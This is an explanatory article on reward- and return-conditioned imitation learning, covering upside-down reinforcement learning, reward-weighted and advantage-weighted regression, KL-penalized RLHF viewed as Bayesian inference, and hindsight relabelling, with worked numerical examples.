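# Reward-conditioned and return-conditioned sequence models: improving behaviour by imitating scored examples

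## Learning from examples and learning from scores

Outcome-conditioned imitation is a family of machine-learning methods that learn from past behaviour and a record of how well it went. A designer labels each piece of recorded behaviour with its result, which may be a number of points, a goal reached or a word such as "good", and trains a model to reproduce the behaviour given the label. To use the model, someone supplies the label of the result they want, called the target label, and the model produces the kind of behaviour that had that label in the data. When the label is a total number of points, the method is usually called return-conditioned supervised learning. Two research groups published versions of the idea for simulated games and control tasks in 2019, and researchers later applied it to sequence models such as Decision Transformer and to language models. It combines learning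 from correct examples with learning from scores, which textbooks treat separately.

### A world with four states

*Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy world with four situations, or states, numbered $s_0$ to $s_3$. In $s_0$ the agent (the program that makes the choices) has two actions. Action $a_1$ earns 2 points and leads to $s_1$. Action $a_2$ earns 1 point and leads to $s_2$, where the game ends. In $s_1$ the only action is $a_3$, which loses 1 point and leads to $s_3$, where the game also ends.

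The points are rewards. An episode is one play from a starting state to an end, and a trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards in an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. A player who starts in $s_0$ gets a return of 1 with either action, because $a_2$ gives 1 point at once and $a_1$ gives 2 points followed by a loss of 1. The return-to-go is the sum of the rewards from the present step onward, so it is −1 for a player who has just taken $a_1$. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It may involve chance, as with a player who takes $a_1$ in three episodes out of four. The behaviour policy is whatever rule, person or mixture of agents produced a set of recorded trajectories.

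### Being told the answer and being told the score

In supervised learning, the learner gets inputs paired with their correct outputs, such as images of printed letters labelled with the letters themselves. It adjusts to reduce a loss, a measure of how far its outputs are from the correct ones. In reinforcement learning, the learner acts and receives a numerical score, but is never given the correct output. In a 2004 book chapter, *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich compare this to walking around with a mobile phone in search of reception. The signal indicator shows how good the reception is where the caller is standing, but not which way to walk.

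Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish feedback that evaluates from feedback that instructs. A score depends entirely on what the learner did, whereas the correct answer is the same regardless. A single score also doesn't show whether another action would have scored higher. In the four-state world, an agent that has only taken $a_2$ has learned that it earns 1 point but has no information about $a_1$. The learner therefore has to explore, which includes trying actions that turn out to be worse. People accept this because they can often score behaviour that they cannot demonstrate. Barto and Dietterich give the examples of playing master-level chess and running a national power grid.

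A supervised problem is easy to turn into a reinforcement problem by making the reward high where the loss is low. Barto and Dietterich say of the opposite conversion, "In general, there is no way to do this," because the two problems have different goals. The goal in supervised learning is to reconstruct a function over all the inputs likely to come up, while the goal in reinforcement learning is to find the one input with the highest reward. One could fit a function to the observed rewards and then look for its peak, but accuracy across most inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for the peak to be in the right place. Sequences of decisions add a further difficulty, because the learner's own choices determine which states it meets next, while supervised learning assumes a fixed supply of inputs.

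### Cloning a demonstrator

If a skilled person can demonstrate a task, supervised learning can in principle be used to learn how to act. Behaviour cloning records what the person did in each state and trains a model to predict the action from the state, with no score in the input. Barto and Dietterich give the example of steering a car. A good driver stays in the lane, so the recordings contain only states in which the car is in its lane. The clone is imperfect, so eventually a small error puts a wheel over the edge of the road, where it has no example to follow. A clone that is right 99.99% of the time on the driver's own states can still crash because of one bad state. ALVINN, an early self-driving system, dealt with this by generating artificial training examples in which the car was already far off course.

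Even without such accidents, imitation limits how well a model can perform. The loss measures agreement with the demonstrator, so a perfect clone drives only as well as its teacher and copies the teacher's bad habits. It may do slightly better if the teacher's mistakes are random and the clone always takes the most common action, but the training doesn't aim for this. A model cloned from a player who takes $a_1$ three times in four will do the same, even if $a_1$ loses a hundred points. Learning from scores doesn't have this limit. Barto and Dietterich cite TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by reinforcement and whose play led human experts to change how they handled certain positions.

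When the recordings come from players of uneven skill, a clone reproduces the mixture of good and bad play. An obvious fix is filtered cloning, which trains only on the best-scoring episodes. This requires enough good episodes to train on, and it discards any information in the poor ones.

### Predicting value, and why it can go wrong

Much of reinforcement learning works by predicting returns. A value function estimates the return that will follow from a state, or from an action in a state, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Dynamic programming computes these values backwards, finding each state's value from the values of the states that follow it. In the four-state world, $s_1$ is worth −1 because $a_3$ is the only way out. Action $a_1$ in $s_0$ is therefore worth 2 − 1 = 1, the same as $a_2$, so its immediate 2 points bring no overall gain. An action's advantage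 is how much better it is, on average, than the behaviour policy's usual action in that state; here it is zero for both $a_1$ and $a_2$. Q-learning, the best-known method of this type, learns action values from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus its current estimate of the best return that can follow. Using one estimate as the training target for another is called bootstrapping.

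Sutton and Barto warn that bootstrapping becomes dangerous when combined with function approximation and off-policy training, both of which practitioners want. They call this combination the deadly triad. Function approximation uses a formula or neural network with shared adjustable weights instead of a separate table entry for every state. Off-policy training uses data from a different policy than the one whose value the program is estimating.

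For example, suppose a program estimates the values of two successive states as $w$ and $2w$, with a single weight $w$, and all rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. If $w$ is 10, the first state's estimate is 10 and its successor's is 20. The update raises $w$ to bring the first estimate closer to the second, but this raises the second by twice as much, so the gap widens. Data from the policy under study would also include visits to the second state, and updates from those visits would lower its estimate, but off-policy data may contain too few of them. Sutton and Barto also work through Baird's 1995 counterexample, which has seven states, eight weights and no rewards. The weights can represent the correct values exactly, yet under off-policy updates they still grow without bound, however small the steps.

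The deadly triad is less clearly a problem in practice than its name suggests. A survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the divergence to bootstrapping methods, which, unlike supervised learners, typically do not minimize any fixed objective. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) starts from the observation that DQN, a Q-learning program with a deep neural network, works despite having all three ingredients. Each ingredient is a matter of degree. For example, counting several real rewards before using the first estimate weakens the bootstrapping. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) acknowledges deep Q-learning's great empirical success but notes that the combination usually has no guarantee of good behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still places deep Q-learning near the triad, and adds that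 the policy produces the data that set the targets, and these targets change the network and therefore the policy. Together, these sources suggest that value learning often works but requires care, and that its failures can be hard to foresee.

Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from a fixed dataset, without further interaction with the environment. It suits settings where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. It is off-policy almost by definition, since it aims for a better policy than the one that produced the data, and if the program overestimates an action that nobody tried, no real reward will correct the error. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) describes an easy case, in which an image classifier was trained by Q-learning on a fixed dataset built from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The reward was 1 for the right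 class and 0 for the others. The classifier reached 95.4% accuracy, against 95.1% for ordinary supervised training. This case is easy because the dataset contains the reward for all ten possible answers to every picture, and because each episode lasts one step, so there is no bootstrapping. A log of a robot's or a player's behaviour contains the reward only for the action taken.

### A mediocre attempt as a perfect example

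Outcome-conditioned imitation can use every attempt in a log of scored attempts as a demonstration, provided the model sees the return as part of its input. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, point out that ordinary imitation needs near-optimal expert data, but that a trajectory with a low return is still a perfect example of how to get that return. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, describes a method that takes rewards as inputs and maps them to actions, whereas standard methods predict rewards.

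Srivastava and colleagues show the result for the four-state world. Their commands have the form "achieve this return within this many steps", where the number of steps is called the horizon. Only three trajectories are possible: $a_2$ from $s_0$, $a_1$ then $a_3$ from $s_0$, and $a_3$ from $s_1$. They take every segment of these trajectories and record its starting state, return, length and first action.

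| State | Return asked for | Steps allowed (horizon) | Action to take | Stretch behind the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | 2 | 1 | $a_1$ | only the opening step of the longer episode |
| $s_0$ | 1 | 1 | $a_2$ | the whole of the short episode |
| $s_0$ | 1 | 2 | $a_1$ | the whole of the longer episode |
| $s_1$ | −1 | 1 | $a_3$ | the closing step, or an episode that starts there |

Nobody had to judge which action was correct. The correct action in the third row is $a_1$ because $a_1$ began the stretch that earned 1 point in two steps. The second and third rows specify the same return and differ only in the time allowed, which is enough to change the action. Even the loss of a point in $s_1$ can be used as an example of how to get that return.

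Someone who asks for 2 points in one step, as in the first row, will get them and then lose one, so the request has to cover all the time that the person cares about. In their experiments, Srivastava and colleagues trained only on stretches that run to the end of the episode, which would remove the first row. The table is also unusual in having only one action per row. If $a_2$ paid 2 points, both actions would satisfy the first command, and the model would have to give each a probability equal to the share of matching stretches that began with it, which is Bayes' rule applied to the log.

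A real log yields far more rows. Schmidhuber calculates that a single trial of 1,000 steps gives roughly half a million training examples, one for nearly every pair of a start and a later stopping point. Most states and requests in a realistic problem will still have no exact match, so a neural network replaces the table and has to generalise from the examples it has. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of hitting a ball. After a few hits of different strength, an agent should be able to work out that more speed takes more force. Whether networks generalise this reliably for returns is an empirical question.

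None of this needs bootstrapping. The label is a total reward that an agent actually obtained, so the training target stays fixed and one element of the deadly triad is absent. However, Sutton and Barto argue that learning without bootstrapping takes more computation and data, partly because bootstrapping lets a learner benefit from recognising a state it has reached before by another route.

The table does not refute Barto and Dietterich's 2004 remark, which Srivastava and colleagues quote at the start of their paper. Srivastava and colleagues get past it by changing the goal to training an agent that follows commands, and they concede that their method does not formally maximize expected return. Finding the highest reward was the obstacle to converting reinforcement learning into supervised learning, and it remains a problem when choosing what to request. Early results were mixed on how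 much this hurts performance. Srivastava and colleagues found their agents competitive with some traditional methods on some tasks, whereas Kumar and colleagues reported that their version performed significantly worse than the best reinforcement learning methods of the time.

### Between imitation and approval

When the scores come from a person, the method falls between two other ways of using that person's knowledge: cloning their own answers and training a model for their approval. This middle position matters particularly for language models. Jaeger and Geiger describe the common form of training for approval, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators rank a model's outputs and the training then maximizes the ranking. Such training can produce answers that no annotator would have written. Some will be better than anything the annotators could write, but others will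 merely be good at getting a high rank.

Outcome-conditioned imitation uses the same judgements differently. An evaluator, which may be a person, a rule or another model, assigns each label. The model takes the label as an input and learns to reproduce the action in the data. In Kumar and colleagues' derivation of their return-conditioned version, the behaviour associated with each return stays as it was in the data, and all the improvement comes from shifting requests towards higher returns. This allows more than cloning does, because the model can learn from poor attempts and the user can ask for the top of the range. It is weaker than maximization, because training on a fixed dataset does not push the model to look for behaviour that would score higher than what the dataset contains. It is also still affected by the evaluator's mistakes, since if bad answers received high marks, asking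 for high marks partly means asking for more bad answers.

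## What a model learns when it imitates behaviour labelled with its result

Outcome-conditioned imitation improves on its data only through the outcome label the user requests, so the size of the improvement depends on what the model has learned to do for each label. For an idealised model, this learned behaviour can be derived exactly in one line of probability theory.

### The loss and its ideal solution

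Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the training loss as

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t}\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, R(\tau)).$$

The sums run over every trajectory $\tau$ in the dataset and every step $t$ within it. The recorded state and action are $s_t$ and $a_t$, and $R(\tau)$ is the return of the whole trajectory. The model's output, $\pi(a \mid s, R)$, is the probability it gives to action $a$ in state $s$ when the label is $R$. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the recorded actions. This is the behaviour cloning loss with $R$ as an extra input. It does not favour high returns, because it weights every step equally regardless of the trajectory's return.

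Suppose the log is endless and the network can represent any function. Take all the steps that share a state and a label, and suppose 70% of them contain action $a$. A model that gives $a$ a probability of 0.7 then has a lower average loss than one that gives it 0.6 or 0.9, and a model that is certain of $a$ has an infinite loss on the other 30%. The ideal model therefore reproduces the frequencies in the log, $P(a \mid s, R)$. Bayes' rule splits this into parts:

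$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{P(a, R \mid s)}{P(R \mid s)} = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(R \mid s, a)}{P(R \mid s)}.$$

Here $\beta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the behaviour policy takes $a$ in state $s$. The fraction is how often $a$ led to the return $R$ from that state, divided by how often the behaviour policy got $R$ from that state overall. If $a$ led to $R$ twice as often as average, its probability doubles.

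The factor $P(R \mid s, a)$ describes what happened when the behaviour policy took $a$ and then continued as usual. A strong opening move therefore gets little credit if the players in the log usually played badly after it. The denominator $P(R \mid s)$ is the return coverage, the probability that the behaviour policy obtains the requested return from that state. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, restate the formula for continuous returns using probability densities, and note that it can be undefined where the density of the requested return is zero. A trained network will output some action for such a request, but Bayes' rule no longer determines which. Real networks also deviate from the formula on requests that the data do cover. When Wachi and colleagues conditioned trained policies on a target total safety cost,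 the actual cost was too high on some tasks and needlessly low on others.

### Three actions and one top score

Consider a single decision with three possible actions. The behaviour policy takes them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they earn the top score with probabilities 0.05, 0.2 and 0.8. All other attempts score zero. A typical log of 1,000 attempts looks like this:

| Action | Times taken | Top scores | Share of all top scores |
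|---|---|---|---|
| First | 600 | 30 | 18% |
| Second | 300 | 60 | 35% |
| Third | 100 | 80 | 47% |
| Total | 1,000 | 170 | 100% |

The last column gives the ideal model's policy when someone asks for the top score. For the third action, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.17, or about 0.47. An agent following this policy gets the top score in 0.18 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.47 × 0.8 of its attempts, or about 46%. The rate was 17% for the behaviour policy and would be 80% for an agent that always took the third action.

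The gain has a simple form. Write $p_a$ for the success probability of action $a$. The new success rate is the average of $p_a^2$ under the behaviour policy divided by the average of $p_a$, which equals

$$\text{old success rate} + \frac{\text{variance of } p_a}{\text{old success rate}}.$$

In the example this is 0.17 + 0.0486/0.17, or 0.456. Variance is never negative, so for a single decision scored as success or failure, asking for success cannot make the ideal model worse than the behaviour policy. The model does better than the behaviour policy whenever that policy mixes actions of different quality, but asking for success has no effect if all the policy's actions are equally good.

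The result still falls well short of maximization, because the formula rescales the behaviour policy's action probabilities instead of discarding them. The first action succeeds only one time in twenty, but it is still chosen 18% of the time because the behaviour policy took it so often. If the behaviour policy had taken the third action 1% of the time and the second 39%, a request for the top score would produce the third action in only 7% of attempts, even though it would still succeed 80% of the time. Overall success would be about 20%. A maximizer given the three success rates would choose the third action in both cases.

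A designer could also have the agent always take the action to which the model assigns the highest probability. In the original example that is the third action, so success rises to 80%. In the version where the third action is rarer, it is the second action, and success stays at 20%. This method therefore finds the best action only when that action was common enough in the data. The designer can also collect new attempts with the improved policy and train again, which raises success further.

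The same model also learns to imitate failed attempts. When someone asks for a score of zero, it takes the first action 69% of the time and succeeds in 11% of attempts. If 17% of requests were for the top score and the other 83% were for zero, the model would reproduce the behaviour policy exactly.

### How far a request moves the model from its data

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For two distributions $q$ and $p$ over trajectories it is

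$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{\tau} q(\tau)\log\frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)}.$$

It is zero if the two are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Conditioning on an event removes every trajectory in which the event did not happen and scales up the rest so that their probabilities sum to one. If the event had probability $p$, each remaining trajectory becomes $1/p$ times as likely. The logarithm in the sum is then the same for all of them, so the KL divergence is $\log(1/p)$. For the top score in the example, it is $\log(1/0.17)$, or 1.77 nats. No other distribution that guarantees the top score is closer to the data, because any other would also change the relative probabilities of the successful trajectories, which adds to the divergence.

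This figure also limits how much a request can change the policy. No action can become more than $1/p$ times as likely, which is 5.9 times here, and the third action became 4.7 times as likely. An action that the behaviour policy never took keeps a probability of zero. Always taking the third action would mean multiplying its probability by ten, a move of 2.30 nats, so no request for an event of probability 0.17 can produce that policy. Rarer events allow larger moves, but the limit grows slowly, to 6.9 nats for an event that happens once in a thousand attempts and 13.8 for one in a million, and the model has fewer examples of rarer events to learn from.

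Of the 1.77 nats, 0.57 come from the change in action probabilities, which the agent controls. The other 1.20 come from better outcomes for the same actions, which it can't control. Every attempt in the conditional distribution ends in the top score, but the agent gets it 46% of the time. If each action always led to the same result, the whole distance would come from the change in action probabilities, and an agent asked for the top score would get it every time.

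Staying close to the logged data also has a benefit, because the model then keeps mostly to behaviour that the evaluator has scored.

### Keeping only the successes

Filtered cloning gives the same answer in this example. A clone of the 170 successful attempts takes the three actions 18%, 35% and 47% of the time. In general, filtered cloning conditions on a return at or above some threshold, while return-conditioned supervised learning conditions on one particular return. The two conditions are the same here because there are only two possible scores.

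The methods use limited data differently. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that filtered cloning on the best fraction $\rho$ of $N$ trajectories learns from only $\rho N$ of them, while the return-conditioned model trains on all $N$ and can produce a different policy for each requested return. In a lookup table, the extra trajectories would not help with a high requested return, because the 830 failures would fill a different row. They help only if the network shares what it learns across returns. For example, the network may learn from a robot's poor runs how its legs respond to its motors, which is also useful in good runs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect return-conditioning to perform better when low-scoring trajectories contain such information. They add that a policy for every return is a harder function to learn, which may require a larger network and cancel some of the gain.

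### Using the score as a weight

A designer can also leave the score out of the input and use it to weight each example in training. This idea is older than return-conditioning. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) studied the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule Hinton proposed in 1989 that does not rely on following a gradient. They showed that under certain conditions the rule always raises the average return, even when it changes the parameters greatly. Their proof maps the rule onto expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between weighting the data and refitting a model to the weighted data.

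If rewards lie between 0 and 1, we can treat each one as the probability that its action succeeds. Multiplying each action's probability by its reward and rescaling then gives the probability of that action given success, by Bayes' rule. The variance formula gives the resulting increase in expected reward.

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, extended this framework to robot arms. The framework needs positive rewards because it treats them as an unscaled probability distribution, so Peters and Schaal passed the rewards through an exponential function and adjusted its steepness during learning. Each round is then a regression that gives better-scoring motor commands larger weights. After about two hours of real-time training, a simulated arm with three joints produced commands almost identical to the mathematically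 optimal ones. An arm with seven joints trained for about six hours and followed the desired path almost as accurately, although its commands were further from the optimum.

In its usual form, reward-weighted regression gives each recorded action the weight $\exp(R/\lambda)$. The positive number $\lambda$ is the temperature, and the lower it is, the more the best examples dominate. (Most papers write $\beta$ for the temperature, but here $\beta$ is the behaviour policy.) Even a very low temperature does not give maximization in the three-action example. As the temperature falls towards zero, the failures lose all their weight relative to the successes, and the regression comes to imitate only the 170 successful attempts. The resulting policy again chooses the three actions 18%, 35% and 47% of the time and succeeds 46% of the time. The weights apply to individual outcomes, so a lucky success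 with the first action counts as much as a typical success with the third.

The outcome changes if the weight depends on an action's average result. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, look for the policy that improves most on the behaviour policy while staying within a fixed KL divergence of it. Their solution is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\beta(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

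where $A(s,a)$ is the advantage and $Z(s)$ rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the advantages are exact averages, a low enough temperature does push nearly all the probability onto the best available action. This requires a good estimate of each average, however, and in practice the method computes weights from returns in the log and a learned value function, so some of the luck in single outcomes can remain.

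Subtracting the state's value from the return gives the advantage. Within one state, this subtraction doesn't change the solution, because $Z(s)$ cancels its effect, but it matters when one network learns from many states at once. Without it, examples from states where returns are generally high get the largest weights, even if the recorded action was poor for that state. Peng and colleagues report that the subtraction brought a large improvement. They also had to cap the weights, because the exponential occasionally produces one large enough to disrupt training.

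### Splitting the optimum into imitation and a request

Kumar and colleagues arrive at return-conditioning from the same kind of problem. They look for the distribution over trajectories $\tau$ and returns $R$ with the highest average return, subject to a limit on its KL divergence from the data distribution $p_\beta(\tau, R)$. The usual method for such a problem adds the limit to the objective with a multiplier, which becomes the temperature $\lambda$, and finds where the derivative is zero. The solution is

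$$p^*(\tau, R) \propto p_\beta(\tau, R)\,\exp(R/\lambda).$$

This is an exponential tilt of the data: each trajectory keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its return. (In their notation the factor is $\exp(Z/\beta)$, with $Z$ for the return.) Training a policy to match the tilted distribution directly would give weighted regression. Kumar and colleagues instead write each joint probability as the probability of the return times the probability of the trajectory given that return. The factor $\exp(R/\lambda)$ depends only on $R$, so it affects only one of the two parts:

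$$p^*(\tau \mid R) = p_\beta(\tau \mid R), \qquad p^*(R) \propto p_\beta(R)\,\exp(R/\lambda).$$

The first equation is imitation given the return, with no weights. The second gives the distribution of returns to request, which is the distribution in the data shifted towards high returns. In the three-action example, a temperature of 1 raises the share of requests for the top score from 17% to 36%, and the agent's success rate to 23%. As the temperature falls towards zero, the share approaches 100% and the success rate approaches 46%. Reward-weighted regression gives the same success rates at each temperature. For a single decision, it blends the policies for all the returns into one, in the proportions given by $p^*(R)$, while a return-conditioned model keeps them separate and lets the user choose a return.

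To derive a policy from imitated trajectories, Kumar and colleagues write the probability of a trajectory given $R$ as the product of the policy's action probabilities and the world's ordinary transition probabilities. This is exact if the result of each action is certain. If chance plays a part, high returns are partly due to luck, which the agent cannot reproduce by choosing the same actions. This is why, at a very low temperature, the optimal distribution in the example gives the top score every time, while the agent gets it less than half the time.

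In practice, Kumar and colleagues modelled the distribution of requests as a bell curve, updated it as better returns came in, and at evaluation asked for one standard deviation above its mean. They expected unweighted training to be more stable than weighted regression, because exponential weights give most poor trajectories almost no influence and so shrink the effective amount of data. In their benchmarks, however, adding exponential weights to their return-conditioned method improved it substantially, and they found no problem from the smaller effective sample. Using the advantage as the label also worked much better than using the return. On fixed datasets from a partly trained policy, the return-conditioned version did about as well as behaviour cloning, so the improvement that the ideal formula allows may not appear at all.

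### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The exponential tilt also appears in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\pi_0$ is the original model, $x$ a piece of text and $r(x)$ its reward, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

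Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model is $\pi^*(x) = \pi_0(x)\exp(r(x)/\lambda)/Z$, with $Z$ again a scaling constant. The proof is short. Solving this expression for $r(x)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof for an agent's whole trajectories.

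The solution has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and $\exp(r(x)/\lambda)$ in place of the likelihood, which weights each text by the evidence for it. Conditioning on a label is the case in which the evidence is yes or no. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Texts with a curse word get probability zero, and all others have their probabilities multiplied by $1/Z$, where $Z$ is the probability that the original model produces a clean text. The KL divergence of the updated model from the original is therefore $\log(1/Z)$ nats, as it is after conditioning on any event of probability $Z$. With a graded reward, the temperature $\lambda$ sets the strength of the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update as modest when the KL penalty is strong, and as treating the evidence as absolute truth when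 the penalty is weak.

In the three-action example, suppose each action's reward is its true success probability and the penalty applies to the action probabilities.

| Policy | First | Second | Third | Top score | Distance in actions (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 17% | 0 |
| KL penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 23% | 0.03 |
| Request for the top score | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 46% | 0.57 |
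| KL penalty, $\lambda = 0.25$ | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 55% | 0.86 |
| KL penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 79% | 2.22 |
| Maximization | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80% | 2.30 |

By construction, the KL-penalized solution has the highest success rate for the distance it moves. At 0.57 nats it would reach about 47%, and requesting the top score reaches 46% at the same distance. A developer who uses a penalty can move the model further by lowering the temperature, whereas the frequency of the top score in the log fixes how far requesting it moves the model. Moving further also requires accurate rewards for the actions that become common.

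A model trained to maximise reward without a penalty would ideally produce only the one text that scores highest. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point to experiments in translation, summarisation and dialogue in which training without a penalty made text less fluent and less varied. They stress that even a perfect reward would not prevent it. A model that imitates high-scoring text has no such tendency, because it would ideally keep all the variety in the high-scoring examples.

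The two kinds of training also measure the divergence in opposite directions. KL-penalized reinforcement learning minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, an average over the model's own outputs, while supervised training minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, an average over the target's. A perfect network would reach the target either way, but a network too small to match it will behave differently in the two cases. Supervised training penalizes the network heavily for giving almost no probability to an example, so the network spreads its probability widely and may produce outputs that lie between the good examples. Reinforcement learning penalizes it only slightly for leaving out some of the good outputs, but heavily for producing outputs that the target rules out.

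Korbak and colleagues conclude that the KL-penalized method succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. They argue that maximizing reward without the penalty degrades the model, while methods that match a target distribution but are not equivalent to reinforcement learning obtain results comparable to those of the penalized method. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case of such matching. However, the theory describes where training would end if it ran to completion, and explains less about how the model gets there. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain why the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that an explicit penalty often makes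 little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance.

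## Relabelling past attempts and repeating the cycle

In the three-action example, one round of training on a fixed log improved the model's policy but didn't make it optimal. Several of the main methods therefore repeat outcome-conditioned imitation in a cycle. In each round, the model acts, the designer labels the new attempts with their results, and the model trains on them. But the labels carry little information when nearly every early attempt fails, and a new round of data isn't always better than the last.

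### Turning a miss into a hit

Suppose a robot has to push a box to one spot on a table and gets a reward only if the box arrives there. Early in training, nearly every push misses, so nearly all the attempts have the same score. Hindsight relabelling replaces the target spot with the spot where the box stopped, so the miss becomes an example of how to reach the new target. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not how the box slides.

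Leslie Kaelbling published the idea in 1993. According to *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), she showed that a program can reuse a step recorded while pursuing one goal for any other goal, if it can work out the step's reward under that goal.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) combined relabelling with deep networks and illustrated it with a bit-flipping puzzle. The state is a row of $n$ zeros and ones, and each action flips one of them. The agent has $n$ moves to match a random target row, and every move scores −1 until the rows match. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that starts by moving at random will almost never receive a reward other than −1.

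In a three-bit puzzle, an agent starts at 000 and tries to reach 111. It flips the first bit, then the second, then the first again, ending at 010, and each move scores −1. The program stores these moves with their original goal, then stores a second copy with 010 as the goal, which changes the last score to 0. It trains on both copies with DQN, a deep Q-learning algorithm. DQN solved puzzles of only up to 13 bits without the relabelled copies, but easily solved puzzles of up to 50 bits with them. At 50 bits, nearly every target is new to the agent.

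This method still learns a value function to compare actions, because relabelling only supplies rewards to learn from. The comparison matters even in the three-bit puzzle, where the relabelled episode took three moves to get from 000 to 010, although flipping the second bit would have done it in one. If that direct move appears anywhere in the log, Q-learning can rate it above the detour, which scores two points lower.

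Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, to slide a puck to a place beyond its reach, and to lift a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was at its target. DDPG, the underlying value-learning method, failed at all three tasks without relabelling and solved them almost perfectly with it. The lifting task was made easier by starting half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after retraining with noise added to its observations. With the more detailed rewards they tried, which were based on the object's distance from the target, the arm failed at every task even with relabelling, and it sometimes learned not to touch the box at all.

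The best substitute goals were those the arm reached later in the same episode, with four or eight relabelled copies of each step. Performance fell with more than eight copies because too little of the data still had its original goal. Vazaios (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, found a similar trade-off after adding relabelling to AlphaZero, a program that plans by searching through possible moves. The program learned poorly with too few relabelled samples and became less stable with too many.

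### Imitation without a value function

Goal-conditioned supervised learning, introduced by Ghosh and colleagues, keeps the relabelling but uses no value function. It treats the recorded action as the correct answer for the goal that the agent reached. If an agent took action $a$ in some state and was in state $g$ ten steps later, the training example is "from this state, to be at $g$ in ten steps, take $a$". An episode of 50 steps gives 1,225 such examples, one for each pair of an earlier and a later step. The model trains on them by ordinary behaviour cloning with the goal as an extra input, then collects new episodes by aiming at goals the designer cares about.

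In the three-bit puzzle, this model would learn to flip the first bit of 000 when someone asks for 010 in three moves. This works because the agent has two moves left to flip the second bit and undo the first flip. The objective depends only on where the agent is at the end of the episode, so it doesn't favour short routes. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the model could in theory learn roundabout behaviour, but found its routes fairly direct in practice.

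Goal-conditioned supervised learning was tested on five simulated tasks: moving through four rooms, pushing an object, landing a spacecraft, opening a door, and turning an object with a robotic hand. It was compared with PPO, a widely used method that improves a policy directly from its own recent episodes, and with a value-learning method that used hindsight relabelling. It roughly matched or beat both on every task except opening the door, where PPO was slightly ahead. Its lead was large on the pushing and robotic hand tasks. It was also less sensitive to settings such as network size.

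In these experiments, the model learned much more slowly when Ghosh and colleagues collected all the data with one fixed policy instead of repeating the cycle. Relabelling only with goals at most three steps away also hurt performance. The method relies mostly on the policy's own randomness to discover new behaviour, which they describe as its main limitation.

Their theory gives two guarantees. The first covers any world. Let $J(\pi)$ be the probability of ending at the requested goal, and $J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi)$ the average log-probability that the model gives to the recorded actions of an episode. Then

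$$J(\pi) \ge J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi) - 4T(T-1)\alpha^2 + C,$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode, $\alpha$ is the largest change in action probabilities from the policy that collected the data, and $C$ does not depend on the new policy. Training raises the first term on the right, so it raises a lower bound on success. A higher lower bound doesn't guarantee more success, however, and this one can be very loose. In a 50-step episode, a change of just one percentage point makes the penalty 0.98, while $J$ itself can only range from 0 to 1.

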